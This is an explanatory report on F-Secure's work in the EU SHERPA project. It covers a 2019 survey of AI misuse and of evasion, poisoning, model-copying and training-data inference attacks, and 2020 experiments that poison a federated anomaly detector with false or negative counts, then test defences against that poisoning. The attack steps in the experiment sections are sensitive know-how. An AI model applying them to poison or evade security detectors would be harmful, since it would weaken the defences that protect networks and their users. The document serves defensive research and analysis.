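# The SHERPA Project's Work with F-Secure on Machine Learning Security

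## What SHERPA was and what F-Secure did in it

SHERPA was a European research project on the consequences of artificial intelligence and big data for ethics and human rights. The European Union funded it under grant 786641 of Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. The project's full title was *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems – a European perspective*. "Smart information system", or SIS, was its term for a system that combines AI with big data analytics. Bernd Stahl, a professor at De Montfort University in Leicester, coordinated the work of eleven partners from six countries. One of them was F-Secure, a Finnish cyber security company, which led the research on how people misuse and attack such systems.

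The project ran from 1 May 2018 to 31 October 2021 and cost €2,865,947, all funded by the EU. These figures come from Opendata, web and dolomites' *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)*, a copy of the EU's open data on its grants, and they agree with the amounts that CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists for each partner. F-Secure received €298,125, a little over a tenth of the total and the sixth largest share. The other partners included three universities, the Dutch standards institute, an office for research ethics committees in Bonn and the research company Trilateral, which received the largest share, about €434,000.

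The partners planned mostly social research and advocacy. According to the objectives on CORDIS, they would write case studies and scenarios, commission artistic representations, and gather views through interviews, an online survey and a Delphi study (a survey in rounds, in which experts see one another's answers and can revise their own). They would then propose technical and regulatory options, test them with focus groups and promote the best ones. The grant was a "coordination and support action", which the EU uses mainly for networking, awareness-raising and policy advice, so the laboratory experiments that F-Secure ran in 2020 were something of an exception. Two of the 26 deliverables listed in CORDIS's *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* come from F-Secure's security research.

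### Why an ethics project wanted a security company

When the first security report came out in July 2019, Stahl argued that ethical work on AI must rest on "a sound understanding of technical capabilities as well as vulnerabilities" (*If AI could feel, it would fear cyber attacks from people*, Global Security Mag, 2019, a reprint of F-Secure's press release). Stahl looked to F-Secure, the only partner from the cyber security industry, for that understanding, particularly of how malicious people could use AI to undermine trust in society.

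The argument is a good one, though the compliments around it carry little weight because they appeared in the press release of the partner they praise. Ethical reviews of an AI system tend to concentrate on what its developer intended or overlooked, such as whether the training data were biased or whether the people in the data had consented. But an attacker can use a well-meant system to cause harm that the developer never intended. In *Adversarial Attacks Against AI*, the F-Secure researcher Andrew Patel (2019) described an attacker who uses fake accounts to teach a browser's auto-complete function to suggest the word "fraud" after a company's name. The company's reputation suffers for a long time, even after somebody corrects the suggestion. A review limited to bias and consent could miss this risk.

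Security also raises ethical questions. The same press release gives the example of a company that intrudes on its users' privacy by monitoring them more closely to catch attackers. F-Secure had engineers who could build the monitoring but, by its own account, less experience in judging whether it was acceptable. In an interview on F-Secure's blog, Patel said the company would give the other partners its technical research and get an ethical evaluation of it in return.

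F-Secure also had more practical reasons for taking part in Horizon 2020. In *Case F-Secure*, a set of slides on the website of the funding agency Business Finland, Marko Komssi wrote that the company wanted long-term funding for strategic technology research, "thought leadership" (a reputation as a source of new ideas), and a network of research partners in Europe. SHERPA was one of five Horizon 2020 projects he listed. The others, such as SIFIS-Home, which dealt with smart home security, were closer to the company's usual business.

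Komssi's slide also links to Project Blackfin, F-Secure's own research programme. The company launched Blackfin in November 2019 to develop the decentralised AI in its products for detecting and responding to intrusions, as insideBIGDATA's *Why AI Will Be Inhuman* (2019) reported. Many small AI agents would cooperate, somewhat like a swarm of insects, in place of one central intelligence. A company building such a system needs to know what happens when one agent is hostile. F-Secure's later SHERPA research addressed nearly that question, and *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) credited the research to both projects. The EU grant therefore helped pay for research in which F-Secure had a commercial interest. That interest probably had some influence on the choice of subject, but it is no reason to distrust the results.

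### The people and their reports

F-Secure's research for SHERPA falls into two parts, with largely different people behind each.

Patel was the public face of the first, a 2019 report on the misuse of AI and attacks on machine learning. Patel had joined the team behind F-Secure's malware detection engine in 2008 and later moved to the company's Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence, opened in 2017. F-Secure's *5 adversarial AI attacks that show machines have more to fear* calls Patel "a major contributor" to the report. The press release credits the study jointly to F-Secure and its SHERPA partners, rather than to Patel alone.

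The second part was a 2020 experimental study of attacks on one security model and defences against them. Alexey Kirichenko, F-Secure's research collaboration manager, and Samuel Marchal, a senior data scientist, worked on it throughout. David Karpuk wrote up the attacks with them for a general audience. Setareh Roshan, a data scientist, co-wrote the half on defences. The university repository also lists Stahl and Doris Schroeder as authors for this half, but the document itself lists them as reviewers.

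SHERPA numbered its deliverables, the reports that a project owes the EU under its grant, and the two numbers to remember are D1.3 and D3.5. The main outputs came out in this order:

- **July 2019:** F-Secure announced D1.3. The repository files it as *D1.3 Cyberthreats and countermeasures*, while the report's own title is *Security Issues, Dangers and Implications of Smart Information Systems*.
- **By 11 July 2019:** F-Secure's blog ran four articles with excerpts from D1.3. Among them were F-Secure's *Malicious Use of AI*, Patel's article on adversarial attacks and F-Secure's *Mitigations Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019).
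- **24 September 2020:** The first part of D3.5, on attacks, appeared as Kirichenko and Marchal (2020), *D3.5 Technical Options and Interventions (Interim report)*.
- **6 October 2020:** A shorter account of the same experiments followed from Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*.
- **30 October 2020:** F-Secure delivered the second part of D3.5, on defences, by Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*.
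- **22 April 2021:** Patel posted the follow-up article on defences.

F-Secure's staff also contributed to work that other partners led. Kirichenko wrote SHERPA's 2019 case study, *Smart Information Systems in Cybersecurity*, with Kevin Macnish and Ana Fernandez Inguanzo. It combines a literature review and an interview with four employees at a large telecommunications company. Kirichenko and Patel also co-wrote a 2021 paper on AI and human flourishing in the *Journal of Business Research*, with Stahl as first author and six others.

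The documents from this work now appear under two company names. In March 2022 F-Secure's corporate security business was renamed WithSecure (WithSecure, 2022), and that June the consumer business became a separate company that kept the F-Secure name. F-Secure's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) therefore describes a seller of consumer security products, while CORDIS now lists WithSecure as a SHERPA partner. Most of the research also went to WithSecure. Its website hosts the October 2020 article and the company's *Project Blackfin*, and Marchal continued there as a researcher on AI and security. Patel's articles, however, carry the address of F-Secure's blog.

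### Training a model, and attacking one

Both parts of the research assume some knowledge of machine learning, which Patel defines as "training a function – not a computer – to perform a task". A function here is a rule that turns an input into an output, and engineers call the trained function a model. An app that predicts how long a drive to work will take, for example, starts with a poor rule, compares its predictions with the times of past journeys, and adjusts the rule a little whenever the two disagree. After enough journeys the predictions become useful. The model learns from the data how much rain or a Monday morning adds to the drive, without anyone specifying it, so whoever controls the data has a good deal of control over the model.

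A classifier is a model that labels its input. Given a photograph, it scores each possible label, such as "dog" or "cat", and assigns the one with the highest score. Developers usually train a classifier on examples that are already labelled correctly.

Labelled examples are scarce in security because attacks are rare and new ones look different from old ones. An anomaly detector avoids this problem by learning only what is usual. A bank's detector might learn that a customer buys groceries and train tickets in Helsinki, then flag a purchase of three laptops in another country at four in the morning. That purchase may be legitimate, since the customer could be on holiday. The share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags, called its false positive rate, largely determines whether it is practical to use. What counts as usual also changes, so operators regularly retrain these detectors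 on recent data. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to influence what the detector will accept.

In the 2020 study, the training data came from many computers, which added a further complication. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling this. In data aggregation, each computer, or client, sends its data to a central aggregator, which trains the model. In federated learning, each client trains a small local model on its own data and sends only that model to the aggregator, which combines the local models into a global one. Federated learning reduces traffic because a local model is usually much smaller than its training data. It also spreads the computing work across the clients and keeps possibly sensitive data on the client where it originated.

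Suppose that 1,000 phone keyboards suggest the next word by counting which words their owners type after "see you", and that the average phone has counted "soon" six times and "tomorrow" four times. The phones keep the messages and send only the counts to an aggregator, which adds them up and returns the totals, 6,000 for "soon" and 4,000 for "tomorrow". Every phone then suggests "soon". If one owner sends in a false count of 50,000 for "never" and the aggregator simply adds it to the rest, all 1,000 phones will suggest "never". The aggregator cannot check the false count because it does not have the messages. F-Secure's experiments used a similar model that counted how often one program started another.

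The owner in this example attacked the model during training. An attacker can also deceive a trained model without changing it. For example, a spammer who swaps suspicious words for harmless synonyms until a message gets past a spam filter is making an evasion attack. A spammer who opens thousands of email accounts and marks spam in them as "not spam", so that the filter learns to let it through, is making a poisoning attack. This is also a Sybil attack, which is any use of many fake identities to manipulate a system that relies on the number of users. Patel's articles call evasion an "availability attack" and poisoning one of the "integrity attacks".

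Kirichenko and colleagues consider poisoning the most serious kind of attack on machine learning. An evasion attack has to succeed again with each altered input, whereas a poisoned model keeps making the same mistake for all its users until somebody retrains it on clean data. Retraining is easy for a table of word counts, because the operator can drop the false table and add up the rest again. But somebody has to notice the false table first, and a careful attacker would make that harder by sending a count much smaller than 50,000.

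## The 2019 report on misuse of AI and attacks on machine learning

D1.3 is a broad survey of how AI systems fail and how people abuse them, and only part of it covers evasion and poisoning. F-Secure wrote it with the University of Twente and Trilateral Research, according to a note on Patel's webinar about the report (SHERPA, 2020). The report's four parts cover badly designed models, malicious uses of AI, attacks on models, and mitigations.

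For D1.3, the researchers reviewed published research and news stories and invented short scenarios of what an attacker might do. They ran no experiments. SHERPA's overview, *Security Issues, Dangers and Implications of Smart Information Systems (SIS)*, states that many of the risks had appeared only in academic experiments. The value of D1.3 therefore depends on how well the researchers judged other people's evidence and how accurate their forecasts proved.

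### Badly designed models

Machine learning models can fail without being attacked, and F-Secure sorts these failures by whether they come from the model's design, its training data or the way people use it.

The report's example of poor design is a group of services that decide whether a Twitter account is a bot using only profile details, such as the account's age, name length, follower count, and whether it has a picture. These details have little to do with whether a person runs the account, so the services often misclassify accounts. The poor design is also a security problem because a bot's owner can easily fake most of these details.

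Flaws in training data are harder to notice. Developers normally test a model on examples kept out of its training, but if both sets lack the same kinds of cases, the model will look accurate until real people use it. Data can also reflect past prejudices. Amazon trained a recruitment model on its past hiring decisions, and the model marked down CVs with the word "women's" and favoured applicants called Jared who had played lacrosse.

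F-Secure is also partly wrong about the models that American courts use to predict reoffending. It attributes their racial bias partly to the use of race as an input, but COMPAS, the best known of these models, does not take race as an input. A model can pick up race from other inputs that correlate with it, so removing race would not remove the bias. F-Secure handles this better in the guidelines at the end of this part, where it asks developers to consider home addresses and area codes as well as race.

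F-Secure argued that nobody should use machine learning to grade school essays. Automated graders at the time rewarded long paragraphs and fancy words, and researchers wrote programs that generated nonsense essays that always scored highly. F-Secure considered understanding an essay's content "far beyond the reach" of machine learning. That judgment was fair in 2019 but is now outdated, because language models can discuss an essay's argument in detail.

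### Malicious use

D1.3's main conclusion is that attackers had access to machine learning but put most of their effort into manipulating existing AI systems. Global Security Mag reported that the researchers found "no definitive proof" that anyone was using AI to power cyberattacks. Mikko Hypponen, F-Secure's chief research officer, went a little further in Computer Weekly's *Attacks against AI systems are a growing concern*, saying that no criminal group appeared to be using AI this way, despite some security suppliers' claims. This restraint is to F-Secure's credit, since a security company gains from talk of new threats.

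The reasoning behind the judgement is weaker. F-Secure wrote that outsiders can hardly ever observe how attackers work, so nobody had seen evidence of malicious machine learning, and that attackers were probably not using it much. But if outsiders can hardly ever observe attackers, the lack of evidence is little reason to think they were not using it. F-Secure also makes a better argument, that attackers did not need more sophisticated methods. Most spammers still sent one message to thousands of mailboxes, and defenders still blocked it with a simple matching rule.

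F-Secure's own examples of malicious uses of machine learning also contradict the broad version of the claim, so only the narrower version, about cyberattacks, is defensible. In 2017 people used face-swapping software to put celebrities into pornographic videos, and in March 2019 somebody found a fake Twitter account whose portrait came from an image generator.

The most prominent possible counterexample was Emotet. In February 2019 the security company ESET argued in a report that this malware probably relied on machine learning, because its operators sent different malicious programs to different infected computers and seemed to be avoiding those of security researchers. F-Secure agreed that a model could do this by grouping infected computers with similar features and assigning a program to each group, but thought the behaviour more likely came from hand-written rules, which could take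 only a few lines of code.

#### Automated hacking tools

Security testers already had tools that used machine learning to guess passwords and probe websites for weaknesses. Other tools used genetic algorithms, which create new attempts from the most successful old ones, for "fuzzing" (feeding a program odd inputs until it fails). Criminals can obtain the same tools. F-Secure imagined botnets (networks of hijacked computers) that find their own targets, and malware that analyses the computer it has infected to stay hidden. Pilkey (2019), in *Artificial intelligence attacks*, added that criminals might one day sell such models to one another as "cyber crime as a service".

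By December 2022 not much of this had happened. Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, had commissioned a study from WithSecure, and Patel was again one of the writers. Aksela, Marchal and colleagues (2022), in *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, still found little evidence of such attacks outside impersonation, and repeated the warning that investigators rarely see the attackers' own systems. They did commit themselves to dates, which D1.3 had mostly avoided:

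- **Within two years:** AI-written phishing, impersonation and password guessing.
- **In two to five years:** automated searches for software vulnerabilities, automated attack campaigns and better concealment.
- **After more than five years:** malware that plans and adapts its own attack. A capable model was too large to hide inside malware, and models were poor at generating valid code.

Much stronger evidence came in November 2025, when the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for a handful of important decisions. The attackers relied mainly on open-source security-testing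 tools and wrote little malware of their own.

The proof that D1.3 could not find in 2019 now exists, and its forecast of automation was broadly right. Pilkey's "cyber crime as a service" also exists. In 2023 criminals were selling access on their forums to WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual safety restrictions. The 2022 dates for automated campaigns also look accurate. Aksela and colleagues were less accurate about the causes. They expected attackers to turn to AI as conventional attacks became obsolete, but the group that Anthropic caught used AI to carry out largely conventional techniques with far less human work. Their argument about the size of models also matters less now, because an attacker can run a model elsewhere instead of hiding it inside the malware.

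#### Phishing and synthetic media

For phishing, F-Secure's main example was SNAP_R, a tool that researchers at the security company ZeroFOX built in 2016 to write tailored messages to people on social media. F-Secure judged it too cumbersome for criminals, who could write a convincing parcel notice by hand and send it to millions of people. That was probably correct at the time, but the advantage of hand-written phishing was already shrinking. Aksela and colleagues cite an experiment in which SNAP_R produced messages four times faster than people did and got more recipients to click. Models such as GPT-3 later made the writing much better.

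The forecast about synthetic voices came true fastest. F-Secure warned that fraudsters would use them to telephone a company's finance staff, pretend to be the chief executive and demand an urgent transfer. A poor phone line would hide the flaws in the voice. Aksela and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which a fake executive's voice cost a British energy company $243,000. In a 2020 case they describe, fraudsters imitated a company director to order transfers of $35 million, and a bank manager carried out some of them.

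F-Secure also described DeepLocker, which IBM demonstrated in 2018. It hides encrypted malware in a harmless program. A neural network produces the key only when it recognises the intended victim, for instance by face or location, so an analyst who does not know the victim cannot unlock the malware. F-Secure thought the technique might attract governments.

#### Disinformation

D1.3's long section on disinformation is its weakest. Many of the examples involve little machine learning. In 2017, for instance, Jeff Kao discovered that someone had generated over a million comments to the US communications regulator in favour of repealing net neutrality, but they had simply swapped words for synonyms. F-Secure also refers the reader to a Channel 4 television drama for some details of the Brexit campaign.

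The report also includes a more speculative argument from the AI researcher François Chollet. A social network that wanted its users to hold certain opinions could show posts expressing those opinions only to people who would approve, and posts expressing opposing opinions only to people who would attack them. Users would gradually learn what to post. This could work without false stories or manipulation by outsiders, although Chollet considered outsiders the bigger threat.

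F-Secure predicted that disinformation campaigns would become easier to run and more common. They were very likely to become easier to run once models could write fluent English, as OpenAI's GPT-2 had begun to do in February 2019. Whether they became more common is hard to test, because F-Secure believed that the known campaigns were only a fraction of the total and gave no estimate for 2019 to compare with later years.

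### Attacks on models

Patel divides attacks on machine learning into four classes: integrity, availability, replication and confidentiality.

An integrity attack poisons either the data before training or a live model that keeps learning from its users. The auto-complete scenario is an example, as are attacks on anomaly detectors and federated learning, which F-Secure studied in 2020.

Patel calls evasion an availability attack. A classifier in effect divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the attacker looks for a small change that moves an input across a border. Someone with full access to an image model can slightly alter a photograph of a dog, see the "dog" score fall and the "cat" score rise, and repeat this until "cat" has the highest score. To a person, the photograph still looks like the same dog. In one of Patel's scenarios, an attacker puts stickers on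 road signs so that self-driving cars misread them. Evasion also works with sound. In 2018, researchers in Bochum hid voice commands for speech recognition systems in recordings of birdsong.

In a replication attack, the attacker copies a model without seeing its code by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs and training a substitute on them. Patel describes a scenario in which a company copies a competitor's commercial model and takes its customers. An attacker can also use the substitute to prepare an evasion attack in private, because an altered image that fools the substitute will often fool the original, even if the two models have different designs.

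A confidentiality attack reveals information about the training data. Patel imagines a blackmailer who queries an online medical system and works out that a politician has been hiding a long-term illness. The attack is possible because models often give slightly more confident answers for examples from their training data than for new ones. Patel's account of how to do this is confused. It would train the final detector to distinguish pictures that the model labels as cats from pictures that it doesn't, which has nothing to do with whether a picture was in the training data. In the standard method, attackers train their own imitations of the target model. Because they know which examples they used, they can learn how a model's answers differ between training examples and new ones, then look for the same difference in the target's answers.

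Some of Patel's scenarios are much more realistic than others. Patel had not heard of any real-world evasion attacks of the kinds that researchers had demonstrated on classifiers, language models or game-playing agents. Yet F-Secure's *5 adversarial AI attacks that show machines have more to fear* describes the hijacking of autonomous military drones as "likely possible today", using the same processes as an attack on a video game. This seems overconfident, because an attacker in a game can change the image that the agent receives, while a drone's attacker would have to change what its sensors pick up, from a distance and in changing light. Five years later, TNO (2024), a Dutch research organisation, still found "scant public knowledge" of which attacks on machine learning people were carrying out.

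The names of the classes also cause trouble. The US standards institute, NIST, has its own taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with a new edition in 2025 (AI 100-2), and it sorts the same attacks differently:

| Attack | Class in D1.3 | Class in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Availability | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Integrity | Integrity if it targets particular inputs, availability if it ruins the model in general |
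| Copying a model | Replication | Privacy |
| Inferring training data | Confidentiality | Privacy |

NIST's usage is better. In ordinary security, a service is unavailable when people cannot use it, but people can still use a classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat. Patel defines availability as a model's ability to give a correct verdict, which poisoning also damages. Patel separates the two classes by technique, even though the scheme is meant to classify attacks by motive. The 2025 edition also has a category for attacks that make a generative model break its owner's restrictions on use. D1.3 lacks this category, which is understandable because few people used such models in 2019.

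### Fake accounts and recommender systems

The best real-world evidence in D1.3 concerns recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that a website shows to each user. Many of them rely on a co-visitation graph, in which each item is a point and the line between two items is labelled with the number of times the same user visited both.

Suppose 40 customers of an online bookshop have looked at both a bestselling novel and a cookbook, while only 5 have looked at both the novel and an obscure memoir. The shop therefore recommends the cookbook to anyone who looks at the novel. If the memoir's author opens 36 fake accounts and views both the novel and the memoir from each, the memoir's count rises to 41 and the shop recommends the memoir instead. The author has done this without breaking into anything or changing how real customers behave.

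This is a Sybil attack, and in Patel's terms a promotion attack. A demotion attack instead pushes a rival's product out of sight. Real recommenders are more complicated than this bookshop, and their operators look for fake accounts, so skilled attackers automate their fake accounts to act like ordinary customers. A stricter filter catches more fake accounts but also removes some genuine customers with unusual tastes.

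As evidence that such attacks are common, Patel points out that anyone can find cheap services online that sell fake followers, app ratings, restaurant reviews and search suggestions. This is decent evidence, since sellers would not stay in business without buyers, but it does not show how often the manipulation works. Some of it clearly does, since a nonexistent restaurant became the top-rated one in London on TripAdvisor.

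It is less clear how much of this is an attack on AI. Fake reviews can raise a restaurant's average score on a site that uses no machine learning, and Patel also counts search engine optimisation, which is decades old. The claim that people attack AI "all the time" is true only if AI includes almost any automatic ranking. For SHERPA's purposes this may not matter much, because fake reviews harm the diners they mislead even if the ranking is simple arithmetic. But this broad definition makes D1.3's central contrast, between common attacks on AI and unproven attacks with AI, look sharper than it was.

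### Mitigations

F-Secure summarises six kinds of mitigation from the last part of D1.3. None protects a model against every attack, and one was already in doubt when D1.3 came out.

Adversarial training means making altered inputs in advance and training the model to handle them. The researchers thought it helped only against "the simplest of attack methods", because attackers can always create alterations that the model was not trained on.

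An attacker who makes a small change to an input can normally tell from the model's scores whether the change helped. Gradient masking hides this information by sharpening the borders between labels, so that most small changes appear to have no effect. Two years earlier, CleverHans' *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017) had called masking a flawed defence. The attacker can train a separate model without masking, find altered inputs that fool it, and use them on the protected model, often successfully. Patel describes the same method under replication attacks, so F-Secure should have included a warning about gradient masking in its summary.

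A developer can also put a filter in front of the model to detect or clean suspicious inputs. D1.3 suggests building this filter with a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fakes while another learns to recognise them.

Two of the mitigations, differential privacy and cryptographic methods, protect data but do little against evasion or poisoning. In the version of differential privacy that F-Secure describes, the developer splits the training data among several models and combines their votes on each answer, adding some random noise. Any one patient's record affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote, and the noise hides the change. Cryptographic methods let organisations that distrust one another train or use a model together without revealing their data, but they work with only some kinds of model and can need a lot of computing power.

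D1.3 recommends the defenses against poisoning that web companies were already using. These companies limit how much one user can do, check each newly trained model against expected results, look for abnormal patterns of use, and employ people to write rules and remove content. The researchers considered human work the most effective of these defenses and did not expect this to change soon, since it takes a human to think as creatively as a human attacker.

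The 2019 report was pessimistic about automatic defence, with good reason. Nobody can test a model on every possible input, and an attacker needs to find only one that the developer missed. Models also learn from data that strangers supply. A model that retrains every day may no longer behave as it did when its developers tested it, a problem SHERPA calls "behavioural fluidity".

By 2022 the emphasis had shifted to automation, at least for defending organisations against AI-enabled attacks. Aksela and colleagues pointed out that human teams can take hours or days to respond, and concluded that only automated defences on an organisation's own computers could keep up. They still wanted people to supervise these defences and set the overall strategy.

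## The 2020 experiments on poisoning an anomaly detector

For D3.5, F-Secure's researchers ran the kind of experiments that D1.3 had lacked. They used a single anomaly detector, Process Launch Distribution (PLD), which learns how often the programs on a network of computers start one another and flags unusual combinations. They poisoned it in part one and tried to defend it in part two. PLD applies a formula to a table of counts, which makes it far simpler than a neural network. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it partly because simple models of this type are common in security and many other fields.

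### How PLD scores a launch

Programs start other programs all the time. A browser opens a PDF reader, for example. When one program (the parent) starts another (the child), PLD compares how often this pair has occurred with how often it would occur by chance:

score = (times the parent started the child × all launches) ÷ (launches by the parent × launches of the child)

Suppose a network records 1,000,000 launches. The parent made 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, and the child was launched 20,000 times. If programs launched one another at random, the parent would account for 1 per cent of the child's launches, or 200. If it launched the child only twice, the score is 2 ÷ 200, or 0.01, which is suspicious. The real formula also adds small constants to the counts. Kirichenko and colleagues call the score "pointwise mutual information", although that term normally means the logarithm of this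 ratio.

PLD compares each pair with chance because rare programs are usually harmless. If an obscure installer ran ten other programs, one of them a helper that started only five times in total, chance would predict almost no pairings between the two. Their single pairing therefore gets a score of 20,000, and PLD ignores it. A word processor that opens a command line gets a very low score, because both programs are common but the first rarely launches the second. Such a launch often means that somebody has opened a malicious email attachment.

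PLD then ranks all launches by score and sorts them into anomaly categories. Part two numbers these from 1 to 10, with 10 the most suspicious. The top 90 per cent of launches go into category 1, the next 9 per cent into category 2, the next 0.9 per cent into category 3, and so on. Part one numbered the categories 1, 10, 20 and upwards, so its category 50 is category 6 in part two.

As with the phone keyboards, the aggregator simply adds the clients' counts into a global table, so nothing limits how much one client can contribute.

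### Three attacks from one computer

The researchers tested their attacks on data from 247 real clients, which recorded 22,478,835 launches and 41,975 different pairs in one day. The average client reported about 91,000 launches, but one reported 5.6 million, a quarter of the total. This variation helps an attacker, because a client with unusual numbers may just be busy.

The simulated attacker controlled one client for one round of training. The attacker had found a way to misuse a common program and wanted it to start another common program without raising an alarm. The attacker could see the previous global table but not the counts that other clients were about to send.

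The simplest attack raises the target pair's count by reporting launches that never happened. In the invented example, 198 false launches would lift the score from 0.01 to almost 1. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on ten rare pairs. Their first estimates of the count needed worked about half the time, and somewhat larger counts always worked. When one of the two programs was less common, a few hundred or a few thousand false launches were enough, few enough to hide easily among 91,000.

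Another attack lowers the counts of the parent and the child. If both programs look less busy, chance predicts fewer meetings, and the two meetings that did occur look normal. The attacker cannot stop honest clients from reporting launches, so the attacker's client sends negative numbers. This reached category 1 in 70 per cent of cases. Sometimes it overshot, the score itself became negative, and PLD put the pair in the most suspicious category. An aggregator can stop the attack completely by rejecting negative counts, so the researchers left it out of part two. (In a later summary, Patel describes the attack as lowering the pair's own count, which would make the pair look more suspicious.)

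The last attack shifts the thresholds between categories without altering the target pair. Each category holds a fixed share of all launches, so an attacker can push the target up the ranking by filling the bottom with other rare pairs. In one test, 9,047 false launches across 616 pairs moved the target from category 50 to 30 (6 to 4 in part two's numbering). In another, 345,466 false launches across 3,258 pairs moved a different target from 40 to 10 (5 to 2).

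The smaller of these attacks added a tenth of what an average client reports in a day. The larger added almost four times the average and changed the thresholds so much that the researchers thought an automatic alarm should catch it. Reaching category 1 would have taken about 2.2 million false launches, a tenth of the network's total.

These experiments are good evidence that one client can poison PLD, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed, because the researchers tried the threshold attack on only two pairs.

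### EE-detection and its rivals

Part two used a larger network, with about 3,150 clients reporting on a given day. Marchal and colleagues picked five rare pairs as targets, each reported by only one to five honest clients. They then compared their own defence, EE-detection, with four existing ones.

EE-detection examines each client's local model before the aggregator uses it. For each category from 2 to 10, it calculates the share of the client's launches in that category and the share from the category's most frequent pair. An attacker can increase the most frequent pair's share by raising one pair's count, or the whole category's share by adding many rare pairs to the table. In a test on 500 clients, a fairly stealthy attack of 1,630 false launches raised the most frequent pair's share in the target's category from around 0.001 per cent to between 1 and 10 per cent.

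This gives each client 18 numbers, which define a point in 18-dimensional space. The "elliptic envelope" is an oval boundary that the software fits around the points of normal clients. EE-detection discards any local model whose point falls outside this boundary. Marchal and colleagues trained EE-detection only on models they presumed honest, because they had no examples of real poisoning.

AUROR, an older method, also discards suspicious local models. F-Secure's version uses each of the same 18 numbers to split the clients into two groups, treats the smaller group as suspicious, and discards any client that lands there at least four times. An obvious weakness is that there is a smaller group even when nobody is attacking.

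The other three defences are forms of robust aggregation. The median replaces the sum of the clients' counts with the middle value. The trimmed mean drops the largest counts for each pair. Weight normalisation scales every client's table to the same total, so a busy client has no more influence than a quiet one.

The table shows how well the defences worked against attackers who raised the target's count, and how much each defence changed PLD when there was no attack.

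| Defence | One attacking client | Several attacking clients | Average category shift without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EE-detection | Caught every poisoned model | Missed 1 model of 50 for one pair, otherwise none | 0.14 |
| AUROR | Caught 87 to 100 per cent | With 50 clients, missed most models for three of the five pairs | 0.26 |
| Weight normalisation | Protected no pair fully | Protected no pair | 0.75 |
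| Median | Protected all five pairs | Protected one pair against 5 clients, none against 10 | 0.92 |
| Trimmed mean (top 30 per cent dropped) | Protected three pairs | Protected no pair against 5 clients | 0.96 |
| Trimmed mean (top 50 per cent dropped) | Protected all five pairs | Protected one pair against 5 clients, none against 10 | 1.13 |

The median's failure is the most useful result in the study. Most pairs occur on fewer than ten of the 3,149 clients, so a median over all clients would nearly always be zero. The median therefore has to be taken over only the clients that report the pair. Suppose three honest clients report counts of 4, 6 and 9. If an attacker adds one client that reports 50,000, the median rises only from 6 to 7.5. But if the attacker controls five of the 3,149 clients and each reports 10,000, the median of the eight counts is 10,000.

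The median protects an anomaly detector only if most of the clients that have seen the rare event are honest, and there may be only three such clients. The usual condition, that most clients overall are honest, is not enough. None of the robust aggregation methods fully stopped the threshold attack either, because the attacker's client is often the only one that reports the pairs it injects. EE-detection caught all of the models poisoned in this way.

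The researchers had recommended weight normalisation after part one, but in part two they found that it can make poisoning easier, because it shrinks the contributions of busy honest clients and so gives the attacker's client more relative weight. They had also described comparing each client with its past behaviour as promising, but they dropped the idea in part two because storing a history for every client would take too many resources.

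The last column of the table shows how many categories pairs moved, on average, under each defence compared with the original PLD, which adds up all the counts. A shift of 1.13 means that a typical pair moved by about one category. With the median or the heavier trimmed mean, a few pairs moved by five, which could take a highly suspicious pair into category 1, as an attacker would want, without any attack.

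But Marchal and colleagues did not measure how many real intrusions each version of PLD would catch. They assumed the original was best because F-Secure had tested it extensively, but gave no figures from those tests. So I would not call every shift a loss of accuracy, though an operator who has tuned a detector has good reason not to want its categories rearranged.

### The three-month trial

F-Secure also ran EE-detection on an experimental version of PLD from 5 July to 5 October 2020. Over 40,000 local models arrived each day. The researchers trained the detector once, on about 250,000 models from June, and left it unchanged. It discarded between 0.05 and 0.2 per cent of the models each day, or about 40 on average. The rate varied more during the summer holidays but showed no upward trend.

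Marchal and colleagues expected no poisoning during the trial, so they treated these discards as false alarms. Most came from clients that triggered the detector only once. A few dozen clients triggered it between 10 and 45 times, and the researchers examined 20 of them:

- Five were servers running repetitive maintenance tasks.
- Four ran rare but harmless software that launches many programs.
- Three had only just installed PLD.
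- Three were installing or updating software, or troubleshooting.
- Two were undergoing penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- One belonged to somebody doing unusual work, such as analysing malware.
- One was malfunctioning and kept launching the same program.
- One had nothing unusual about it.

The researchers argue that discarding such models can improve PLD. This is convincing for the penetration tests, the malware analysis and the broken computer, because PLD should not learn that an intrusion is normal. It is less convincing for the servers, because PLD will raise more false alarms about them if it never learns what they normally do. Marchal and colleagues accept this drawback and suggest exceptions or a separate model for servers.

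The trial is good evidence that EE-detection takes few resources to run, but it provides little evidence about how well the method protects against attacks, since there were no known attacks to catch. The researchers' remark that the detector seems "immune" to gradual changes in behaviour is too strong, because three months of steady false alarms cannot show that it would have kept catching poisoned models.

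### One detector, two settings

An operator of EE-detection has to choose how readily it discards a model. The researchers used two settings, and the best results did not all come from the same one. In a week of data, the sensitive setting wrongly discarded 6.1 per cent of harmless models and the cautious one 0.1 per cent.

With the sensitive setting, EE-detection caught every model in which a single attacker had raised the target's count. The three-month trial used the cautious setting, for which the researchers reported a perfect result against the threshold attack but no comparable result against count-raising. In an earlier test with nine attacks, the cautious setting missed 23 of 4,500 poisoned models.

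The cautious setting, with a miss rate of 0.5 per cent, did not meet the standard that Marchal and colleagues themselves describe. They say that a single missed model can be enough for an attack from one client to succeed, and that a detection rate of 100 per cent is necessary when the attacker can choose which client to poison. A miss matters less when the attacker uses many clients because, as Patel points out, one missed model out of 50 carries only 2 per cent of the false launches that the attack needs. The miss rate in the trial could also have been different, because the researchers had trained that version on far more data.

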